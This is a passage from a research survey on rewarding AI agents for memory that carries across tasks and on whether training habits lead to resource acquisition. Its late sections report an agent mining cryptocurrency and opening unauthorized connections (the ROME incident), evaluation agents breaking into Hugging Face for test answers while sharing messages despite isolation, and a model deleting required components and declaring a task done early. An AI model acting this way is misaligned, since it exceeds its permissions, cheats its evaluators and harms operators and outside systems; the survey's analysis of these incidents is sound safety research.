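Much of the reinforcement learning that teaches agents to use memory is still limited to one episode. *MemPO*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, trains an agent to rewrite a running memory at every step, and gives the memory tokens extra reward when they make the correct answer more probable. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes models that learned to write, search and reuse files in a workspace that lasts for one episode, and leaves memory across episodes to future work. As in compaction, the memory in both cases helps only with the current task.

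To reward an agent for helping with a later task, the trainer has to include that task's result in the earlier task's credit. The simplest way is to run $K$ tasks in order, keep the memory between them, and add up the rewards:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K$$

If training credits every action in the sequence with $R$, writing a note in the first task can be rewarded for its effect on the fourth. The designers may still call each task an episode and reset its files, but the whole sequence is then what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode.

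The earlier condition for an asset still applies, but the sum now includes uses in later tasks. If the helper script from the earlier bug-fixing example survives from one task to the next, the agent writes it only once and uses 175 turns for ten one-fix tasks, compared with 200 without a script. If every attempt passes comfortably with or without the script, saving those 25 turns does not increase the reward unless the sequence has a shared turn limit or a length penalty.

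Two methods apply this idea to repeated attempts at one task. LaMer, from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), credits actions with rewards from the current attempt and, at a discount, from later ones. In *MAGE* (2026), an agent faces the same task or opponent several times within a "meta-episode" and writes reflections into a memory after its attempts. Training uses the reward from the final attempt.

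The choice of rule can reverse what the agent should do. Suppose it has three attempts and normally passes each with a probability of 0.4. If it spends the first one exploring, its chance of passing that attempt drops to 0.2, but its notes raise the other two to 0.6. The expected credit for the first attempt is then:

| What the first attempt gets credit for | Exploring | Trying to pass |
|---|---|---|
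| Its own result | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All three results, discounted by 0.5 per attempt | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| All three results, discounted by 0.9 per attempt | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| The last result only | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Exploring is worthwhile once the discount factor exceeds about 0.62. When only the last result counts, failing early doesn't lower the agent's score, so it can use all its earlier attempts to gather information. Of the four rules, this one gives the agent the most freedom to explore.

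### Functions saved for the next task

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a method that trains an agent's weights on pairs of tasks. Most of the researchers work at Amazon Web Services. They test SAGE in AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps and groups its 750 tasks into scenarios of three similar tasks. In one task, for example, the agent must text the user's parents and siblings who have no account with the payment app Venmo. In the next, it must text siblings and roommates instead.

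The agent acts by writing code. When it needs several app commands, it defines a function, runs it, and saves it to a library if the function works. In the Venmo example, the trained agent wrote five functions for the first task, including ones to log in and look up contacts, and called all five in the second.

For a pair of tasks with ordinary rewards $r^1$ and $r^2$, each between 0 and 1, the training rewards are

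$$R^1 = r^1 + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1], \qquad R^2 = r^2 + b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second task succeeds and uses a function from the first, and 0 otherwise. The first task can therefore earn twice as much if it leaves a function that the second task uses successfully. If the first task fails, it gets no bonus, even if its function turns out to be useful.

Suppose all eight attempts at such a pair pass both tasks, but the agent uses a saved function in the second task in only two of them. Those two get a first-task reward of 2 and the others get 1, which puts the two 0.75 above the mean and the rest 0.25 below it. Without the bonus, all eight would get the same reward and training on them would have no effect. The bonus rewards saving a function that gets used, even when the agent would have passed without it. The condition for an asset is stricter, because it requires the function to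 improve the result.

Wang and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives. The figures are percentages on AppWorld's standard test set, apart from the average number of steps:

| Training and testing | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a library | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 |
| Library, each task credited only with its own result | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 |
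| Library, bonus whenever both tasks pass | 67.9 | 56.6 | 15.7 |
| Library, bonus for successful reuse (SAGE) | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 |
| SAGE model tested with an empty library | 71.4 | 54.8 | 16.0 |

The second and fourth rows are the best comparison for the effect of credit. In both, functions carried over from the first task to the second during training, but only SAGE rewarded the first task for this. That credit raised scenario completion by 5.3 points, or about three of the 56 test scenarios, and the model also saved and used more functions. The evidence is modest because the scores average three test runs of one trained model, and another training run might have given a different gap.

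The third row shows that extending the credit to later tasks isn't always enough. There, the first task earned a bonus whenever both tasks passed, whether or not the agent had reused anything. The resulting model used saved functions less than the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that most successful pairs early in training didn't involve reuse, so the bonus reinforced working without the library.

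Training on longer sequences, with all three tasks in a scenario, didn't help either, and completion fell to 54.8%. The researchers think that most useful functions come from the first task, so later tasks add little. They also think that the growing differences between libraries made the comparisons noisier. GRPO normally compares attempts from the same starting point, but here an attempt at the second task could score well just because it had inherited a better library.

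Without training, the agent's open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, completed fewer tasks when it had to write functions than when it worked normally, so it was first fine-tuned on 1,129 successful examples from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It therefore learned to write reusable functions by imitation before it was rewarded for reusing them.

They then saved a checkpoint every five steps and kept the one with the best combined task and scenario score on a separate development set. Their standard test keeps the library between tasks in a scenario. If the development test did too, this selection also favoured checkpoints that left useful functions for later tasks.

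### A curator trained on ten tasks at a time

A laboratory can also train one model to manage the memory and leave the model that does the tasks unchanged. In *SkillOS*, researchers at the University of Illinois, MIT and Google Cloud trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the curator, to read the record of each finished task and add, edit or delete short instruction files (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A second model with frozen weights, the executor, retrieves relevant files before its next task.

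Each training sequence starts with an empty collection. It contains ten related tasks for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and for WebShop, a simulated online shop. Sequences of reasoning problems contain between five and twelve. The main part of the reward is the executor's average success after the first task:

$$r^{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{task } i \text{ succeeds}]$$

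The first task doesn't count because the curator hasn't done anything yet. Its first edit can affect nine later tasks, its ninth only one, and its tenth none. But GRPO gives all ten edits the same advantage, so the tenth gets credit for successes it couldn't have caused.

A smaller part of the reward comes from a language-model judge, which checks, among other things, whether future related tasks could plausibly use each file. The curator can therefore still earn reward for writing a good file after the tenth task. As with Carlsmith's profit-maximizing AI, the judge can base reward on a forecast of benefits that arrive too late to affect training.

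In ALFWorld, the executor completed 47.9% of 140 test tasks without memory, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with the trained one. The same trained curator raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger executor it had not worked with in training, from 66.4% without memory to 80.2%. The original executor's gains elsewhere were smaller. Its success rate in WebShop rose from 9.8% to 16.5%, and its average accuracy on the reasoning tests rose from 69.6% to 73.8%.

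When Ouyang and colleagues trained the curator on random sequences instead of related tasks, it reached 57.3% in ALFWorld, 3.9 points lower than with related tasks. The asset condition would predict this drop, since a file about heating food is unlikely to help if the next nine tasks don't involve heating anything. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.6 points across the trained curator's three test runs, so its exact size is uncertain.

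Early in training, the curator almost always added new files. Later, more of its changes were revisions to existing files, and it wrote more files about general strategies, such as how to verify a result or what to do when a plan fails. It rarely deleted anything. In this setting, rewarding usefulness over a longer sequence led the curator to maintain the collection better as well as add to it.

### Memory without credit for later tasks

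An agent can accumulate a large memory even if training never rewards it. MemCon (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Memory as a Controlled Process*) leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A small lookup table controls when to search the memory, how much to retrieve, whether to suggest a plan from an earlier success, and when to consolidate or delete entries. The system automatically saves the record of every finished task, so the memory grows regardless of what the table learns.

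The table learns from one task's result at a time. If the controller makes $n$ decisions during task $i$, it updates its estimate for decision $j$, counting from zero, by

$$Q_j \leftarrow Q_j + \alpha\left(\gamma^{\,n-j-1}r_i - Q_j\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update and $\gamma$ gives less credit to decisions made earlier in the task. The reward $r_i$ depends on whether task $i$ succeeded and how quickly. It includes nothing from task $i+1$ or any later task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that maintaining the memory may help later tasks "without receiving that future credit".

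Suppose that reorganizing the memory lowers the chance of success on the current task by 5 percentage points but raises it by 2 points on each of the next ten. A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure −0.5, so, ignoring the speed bonus, reorganizing loses 0.075 in expected reward on the current task and gains 0.30 over the next ten. A trainer that added up rewards over the sequence, as SkillOS does, would favour reorganizing. MemCon's rule counts only the loss, because it credits the later gain to decisions the controller makes during those tasks, such as searching the reorganized memory.

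MemCon can still learn to use its memory well, because the benefit of a good search usually appears in the same task. With GPT-4.1-mini, it solved on average 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points more tasks across six benchmarks than G-Memory, the memory system it controlled in the main tests, and used 10.9% to 24.1% fewer input tokens. These gains show that learning which memories to use can be worthwhile even without an incentive to build up a memory for later.

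JitRL, the method Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, changes only its store of past experience. After each attempt, a language model scores every step, and the system saves the situation, the action and the discounted total of the scores that followed in that attempt. When the agent next reaches a similar situation, the system shifts its choices towards actions that previously did better than average.

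JitRL was tested on WebArena, a set of realistic websites, by running each task five times in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in about 47% of attempts, compared with 35.6% for an agent that learned nothing between attempts and 41.4% for one that only reread transcripts of earlier attempts. The value JitRL saves for an action counts only results within the same attempt, so it doesn't include the benefit of learning something useful for the next attempt. The software encourages exploration by sometimes giving untested actions an optimistic value, so the agent tries new things without needing to aim for better results in later attempts.

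### The temptation to store everything

Crediting memory entries for results on later tasks is difficult when there are many entries. Suppose an agent writes 50 notes over several sessions, and a final question depends on only one of them. If training gives all 50 the final score, a correct answer rewards 49 irrelevant notes, while a wrong answer penalizes useful notes for a single mistake. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), on a model that writes long-term memories, identifies this as a central difficulty. All-or-nothing scoring adds another difficulty, because small groups of attempts often receive identical scores.

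An agent rewarded whenever its memory contains the right fact does best by saving everything, if extra notes carry no penalty and any fact might come up later. This reward may be the clearest example in this research of one that would favour accumulation for its own sake. Hy-Memory's developers instead reward each change to the memory according to its visible effects, including whether the new fact can still be retrieved and whether the model stored irrelevant text with it.

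SkillOS gives the curator a small reward for keeping the collection short. For each task, this reward is 0.05 times one minus the ratio of the collection's length to the length of the text the curator had to read. Increasing that ratio from 10% to 30% throughout a sequence would lower the reward by 0.01. One additional success in the nine later tasks adds 0.11, so the longer collection raises the total reward if it brings even a tenth of an extra success. The length reward therefore discourages useless padding, but not a large collection that helps even slightly. Removing it lowered success in ALFWorld only from 61.2% to 60.0%.

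### Do frontier developers train this way?

None of these studies reports such training for a frontier developer's production model. Researchers at Amazon and Google helped develop SAGE and SkillOS, but both projects trained modest-sized open Qwen models, and neither paper describes using its method on the companies' own models. DeepSeek, Cursor and Moonshot describe rewards for single tasks in their accounts of production training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their current training to rule out such training.

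Deployed agents can also carry memory between tasks without any such training. Anthropic publishes a collection of skills, folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load as needed, and SkillOS uses a simplified version of the format. Ouyang and colleagues describe Anthropic's collection as manually curated. Rewarding a model for using these skills well would train it to read them, but not to write new ones for later agents.

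Training on sequences of tasks takes more time and compute, which is one reason to keep production training to single tasks. A group of eight SkillOS sequences in ALFWorld requires 80 task attempts, and the tasks in each sequence have to run one after another. Wang and colleagues found that pairing tasks roughly doubled the time needed for the same number of attempts. With software tasks that take hours each, a sequence of ten could run for days before the trainer had a complete grade.

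A laboratory would also need sequences of tasks in which earlier work is useful later. Some suitable tasks may already exist, since one researcher told Barber and Denain that training tasks should be similar to each other and draw on common skills. Several issues from the same repository would be a natural choice. An agent that saved a test program while fixing the first issue could use it for the rest, and a reward covering all the issues would give it a reason to do so.

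## Whether habits from short episodes show up in longer work, 2025–2026

Most published training setups reward a model only for what it does within one task, and a reset then erases whatever it built. In deployment, the model may have files, notes and accounts that last for months. Its behaviour under those conditions was never scored during training, so it depends on the habits the model learned in training and how widely it applies them.

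### Three views of what carries over

Resets, caps and fixed tools may teach agents to finish and stop. The best argument for this is that, over millions of attempts, a model never benefits in one attempt from something it built in another, and it can lose reward for wasted turns. A model trained this way would be expected to treat a task as a job with an end.

In the earlier bug-fixing example, such a model would learn to skip the 15-turn helper script if it trained on single fixes with a length penalty. In a workspace that persisted across 100 similar bugs, it would use 2,000 turns, when writing the script would have cut the total to 1,615. On this view, short episodes make agents somewhat wasteful on long projects and less inclined to accumulate things such as helper scripts.

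The argument better explains why agents finish tasks than why they would stop early. Under a pass-or-fail grade, an attempt scores 0 whether the agent gives up or runs out of turns. Without a length penalty, training therefore gives the model no incentive to give up, even on an impossible task.

The investment view starts from behavior that earns reward within an episode. Huawei's agents learned to read about twice as many files before editing, and Z.AI's agents solved more tasks when training rewarded their summaries. The model's context need not show when the sandbox will disappear. A model that has learned to collect information, save notes and secure access before starting could do the same at the beginning of a month-long project. It wouldn't need a goal that extends beyond the episode, because a familiar situation could trigger the habit.

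But "gathering" covers very different actions. Reading a source file and obtaining a password both prepare an agent for later work, yet a typical coding sandbox contains thousands of files and no useful passwords. Training that rewards reading files doesn't necessarily teach a model to look for credentials, so supporting the investment view requires evidence that models generalize from one to the other.

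Acquisitive behaviour might also appear without being rewarded. Pretraining text describes many people who save money, rent servers or mine cryptocurrency, and a model that samples its actions will occasionally imitate them. Even a very rare behaviour would turn up in a large training run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would have occurred about 53 times. Training discourages such a behaviour only when it lowers an attempt's reward relative to other attempts, and many harmless-looking detours don't.

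The weakness of the incidental view is that it fits almost any strange event after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to compare how often the behaviour occurred before and after reinforcement learning.

These views can each be right about different behaviours. The same model could learn to finish bug fixes quickly and to read widely before editing, and still do something bizarre once in 100,000 attempts.

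### From repository fixes to ten-hour builds

The study by Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI gives the most direct evidence on whether habits carry over to longer work. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on repository and terminal tasks, with each attempt confined to a single context window, and then tested it on six outside benchmarks. The largest tasks are in SWE-Marathon, where agents have up to ten hours to build complete systems such as clones of software products. Experts estimated that some of these tasks would take a person 400 hours.

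| Benchmark | Tasks | Main difference from training | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Different agent software | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
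| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | Corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Builds lasting hours, different agent software | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |

The SWE-Marathon result is the most relevant and the least certain. The model solved one task before training and five after. If training had made no difference, the trained model would still get at least five of those six successes by chance about 9% of the time. Mehta and colleagues don't list this gain among those that are individually statistically significant.

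The evidence for transfer in general is much stronger. Pooled over five independent sets of tasks, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 only once, the improvement has a p-value below 0.001. For the three sets that appeared after Surge AI collected its training tasks, the p-value is 0.004. Each score comes from one test run of one trained model, and Surge AI has an interest in showing that its tasks teach general skills. However, the gain on DeepSWE may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers used the public baseline of 31.0%, although the original model solved only 26.5% in their own run.

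The original model often came close to solving the tasks it failed. The median of its 83 failed DeepSWE attempts passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of the failed attempts broke nothing that already worked. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The model built nearly all of the feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification said and passed all 137.

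Another task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded. The original model succeeded partly by deleting two components that the specification required. The trained model first noted which components had to stay, then changed how they displayed. In both examples, the original model reported the job done too soon.

This supports half of the stopping view. Training on limited episodes made the model better at finishing tasks and reduced the number of steps it took. The median attempt on Terminal-Bench 3 fell from 102 steps to 78, and steps also fell on DeepSWE, as described earlier. However, the researchers counted steps only on those two benchmarks, so the trained model might have worked longer on the ten-hour builds, where persistence would matter most.

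The study also supports a modest form of the investment view, because the trained model prepared its own checks on tasks unlike any in its training. One task was to write a program for a two-dimensional physics problem without access to reference results. The original model wrongly treated the problem as one-dimensional and tested its program on data built from the same mistake. The trained model chose a solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as a test. The test exposed an instability that the model could fix before submitting.

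Mehta and colleagues argue that a way of working transferred, since the training tasks included no physics solvers. They also cite their group's earlier training on office work, which raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3% even though it included no software engineering tasks.

The model tested its work often both before and after this round of reinforcement learning, but it chose better tests afterward. Moonshot had probably already used reinforcement learning on the "before" model, as it did on the earlier Kimi K2, so that version can't be treated as a model without reinforcement learning.

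All six benchmarks still grade one attempt at a time. An agent on a ten-hour build can benefit at hour nine from a tool it wrote at hour one, but nothing it leaves for the next build affects its score. The results therefore suggest that preparation carries over from short episodes to long ones. They don't show whether a model would prepare for a separate task next week, or whether it would seek money or computing power.

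Some laboratories are also lengthening training episodes. Daws (2026), in *Alibaba details QwenGyre to accelerate extreme-horizon agent training*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen researchers train agents on software tasks that last several hours. Long builds would no longer be new to a model trained this way, but working in an environment that keeps its state from one task to the next could still be new.

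### Using experience from earlier tasks

Two benchmarks test agents that can keep what they learn from one task to the next. One of them, *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), gave five agent programs the same task three times in a row, then two variants that changed details such as the website or file name. Four of the programs ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the fifth, Codex, ran on GPT-5.5.

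The table gives the average number of tokens per task, in thousands, for the easy tasks:

| Agent program | First attempt | Third attempt | Change | Second variant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 198.7 | 63.6 | −68% | 139.8 | 95.0% |
| Claude Code | 252.0 | 99.7 | −60% | 104.8 | 91.7% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905.1 | 1,118.7 | −41% | 897.5 | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 355.9 | 226.7 | −36% | 298.6 | 65.0% |
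| Codex | 128.7 | 115.3 | −10% | 157.8 | 85.0% |

All five programs used fewer tokens on the third attempt than on the first, and all except Codex also used fewer on the second variant. Codex used the fewest tokens on the first attempt, so it had less room to improve.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw hardly learns from experience, because the median change in cost across tasks was close to zero. Its average cost nevertheless fell by 41%. This could happen if a few very expensive tasks became much cheaper while most stayed the same, so how much OpenClaw appears to have learned depends on whether one uses the median or the average.

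In a harder test, the agents did a task, then three unrelated tasks, then a variant of the first. GenericAgent's median token use was 29% lower on the variant than on the original task, while OpenClaw's was 22% higher. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenClaw sometimes memorized the answer to a repeated task, which helps little once the details change.

An agent's memory can fail because the agent saves nothing that applies beyond the original task, or because it saves something useful and then doesn't find it. Token use stays flat in both cases, as it would if the agent never tried to save anything. We therefore can't tell from flat token use whether the memory system is poor or the model lacks the habit of saving information for later tasks.

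A falling line is just as ambiguous. Four of the programs ran on the same model, yet their savings on the repeated task ranged from 36% to 68%, so the software around the model clearly makes a large difference. That software may save the record of a task without the model choosing to keep it. According to Jiang and colleagues, reuse of stored prompts also makes Claude Code's and Codex's token counts understate the work they did.

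Investing means giving something up on the present task to do better later, and this benchmark doesn't measure what the model gives up. Researchers could measure this by giving the same model the same first task under two conditions, telling it either that the workspace will remain for 50 similar tasks or that it will be deleted after the first. If, in the first condition, the model did more work that could only help later, it would be investing. Repeating the test without telling the model how long the workspace will last would show its default habit.

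*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model even less choice. It compares 15 memory methods, each connected to DeepSeek-V3.2 through one function that retrieves memories and another that updates them. The test software calls the update function after each episode, whether or not the model would have saved anything.

Results varied widely with the memory method. On four groups of tool-use tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved an average of 45% without memory, 43% with a method called ACE, and 68.5% with the best method, ReasoningBank. On simulated trading tasks, adding ACE cut the success rate from 54% to 14%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a researcher who tested only ACE might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't use experience.

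The questions came in groups that shared background material, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system. Memory seemed to help on difficult questions and hurt on easy ones. Accuracy on the hardest third rose from 0% without memory to 13.0% with ACE, while accuracy on the easiest third fell from 52.1% to 50.0% with the best memory method.

Part of that pattern may come from Wang and colleagues sorting the groups of questions by DeepSeek-V3.2's own score without memory. If those scores also served as the baseline, the hardest third would include groups where the model had been unlucky, and a second run would probably do better on that third with or without memory. The easiest third would tend to get worse for the same reason.

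Memory within an episode helped most when the context window was short. On long tool-use tasks, ReasoningBank raised success from 28.5% to 43.0% with a 16,000-token window and from 39.5% to 48.0% with a 128,000-token window. With the short window, two methods that compress the history did slightly worse than no memory, probably because tool use depends on exact names and values. This supports the claim that good notes help within an episode, though here the memory methods wrote the notes automatically.

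The training studies described earlier give better evidence on whether the habit itself is missing. The base models in AutoCompact and SAGE, both with around 30 billion parameters, needed demonstrations of how to write summaries and reusable functions before reinforcement learning could improve these habits. Stronger models may not need demonstrations, but these two cases make it less likely that agents start saving useful work for later just because they have somewhere to put it.

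### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025), from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the best-known case of an agent acquiring resources during training. The agent was ROME, an open model that the team trained to write software and carry out other multi-step tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

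The team first suspected a wrongly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred intermittently over several runs, at times that matched particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had diverted GPUs to mining and, in one case, opened an unauthorized connection to a computer outside Alibaba's cloud. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

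The team calls these events "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". The phrase could mean that the agent acted to get resources for its task, or only that the actions arose while it was using tools. The account doesn't include any reasoning from the agent that would show which happened.

It's also unclear which model was involved. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* attributes the behaviour to ROME, and the paper refers to reinforcement learning and records from it. But the paper describes the mining in a section about preparing data, and elsewhere describes collecting attempts from several other language models to train ROME. If one of those models did the mining while producing examples, it wasn't being trained with rewards at the time.

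Suppose that it did happen during ROME's reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* describes a reward that is positive only when an attempt passes every unit test. Training divides the attempt into chunks, each usually ending in a tool call, and gives a chunk the credit

$$G = \gamma^{\Delta} R$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $\Delta$ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a value chosen here for illustration, an action 30 chunks before the end would receive 55% of the final reward.

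An agent that mined cryptocurrency and then passed its tests would therefore get some credit for the mining. As with a pointless script, that credit should average out over many attempts, but over only a few, chance could strengthen the behaviour for a while. The pipeline also discards attempts when the reward seems unreliable, for example after a tool failure, so some of these episodes may never have affected the weights.

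The account doesn't include the rewards for these episodes, a comparison with similar attempts where no mining took place, or a count of the episodes. It also doesn't show whether the behaviour became more common, whether the mining earned anything, who controlled any proceeds, or whether they lasted. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment.

The account doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation. Agents routinely run code from public repositories, and some of it could contain a hidden miner. An agent that started such a program would also appear in the logs as the source of the traffic. The team describes the agent as acting "proactively", which counts against an accident, but outsiders can't judge how strongly without the logs.

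### What the incident supports

The incident is hard to reconcile with the stopping view, because the agent had a task and a final grade and still took up mining, which was unrelated to the task. Alibaba's system also had network-access rules for each sandbox, but they evidently didn't contain the agent, and limits that aren't enforced in practice can't teach a model very much. Defenders of the stopping view can reply that nothing in the account shows training rewarding the mining, and that the violations followed no clear pattern over time. If reward had been steadily strengthening the behaviour, it would probably have become more frequent. The lack of a pattern is weak evidence, though, because the firewall reports include only the violations the firewall caught.

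People who favour the investment view can point out that the agent sought computing power, money and outside access, as the early arguments about power-seeking would lead one to expect. But training would have rewarded the mining as an investment only if it improved the test results. The agent would have had to earn the coins, spend them and get something useful in return before the tests ran. In terms of the asset condition, the chance of that is close to zero in a normal coding episode.

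The outside connection is easier to imagine as something the agent sought for later use. In other episodes, an agent might have passed a test because it found a missing package or an answer on the network, and then kept looking for access even when it had no use for it. The reported attempts to reach internal systems would fit this explanation, but the team reports no earlier episode in which access helped, so the habit of seeking it remains a guess.

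If the mining produced coins in an outside account, they could have survived the reset. The model could then use them in a later episode if it had the key to the account, but the reward for that episode still wouldn't count toward the episode that did the mining. Coins that survived would make the incident more serious, but they wouldn't show that training had rewarded it.

The incidental view fits the reported facts best, since the tasks didn't call for the behaviour and the described reward gave no obvious reason for it. But it fits partly because it predicts so little. The idea could have come from pretraining text, the other models' examples or random exploration, and the incidental view doesn't help to choose between them. Counting similar actions in ROME before reinforcement learning and at several points during it would be a good start on telling these sources apart.

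### When outside access raises the score

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by comparison, the agents had a clear use for outside access. According to OpenAI, its models were taking an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions. Because this was an evaluation, training did not reward the break-in as it happened. The break-in does show capable models acquiring access to get a better score, as the investment view would predict.

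Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that investigated the incident, found that about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched for these tests had attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received a task that was unintentionally impossible. A model that had learned to finish and stop would have reported that it couldn't finish. These agents kept going, which might be expected if their training had never rewarded giving up, though many other agents did not join the attack.

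OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. That is nearly 60 each, a lot for agents that GRPO would not reward for helping one another. But the agents were running at the same time, so one that posted a discovery could receive something useful before its own attempt ended. The totals are compatible with agents sharing to raise their own scores, or with sharing that came from the many examples in pretraining text of people working together on a problem.
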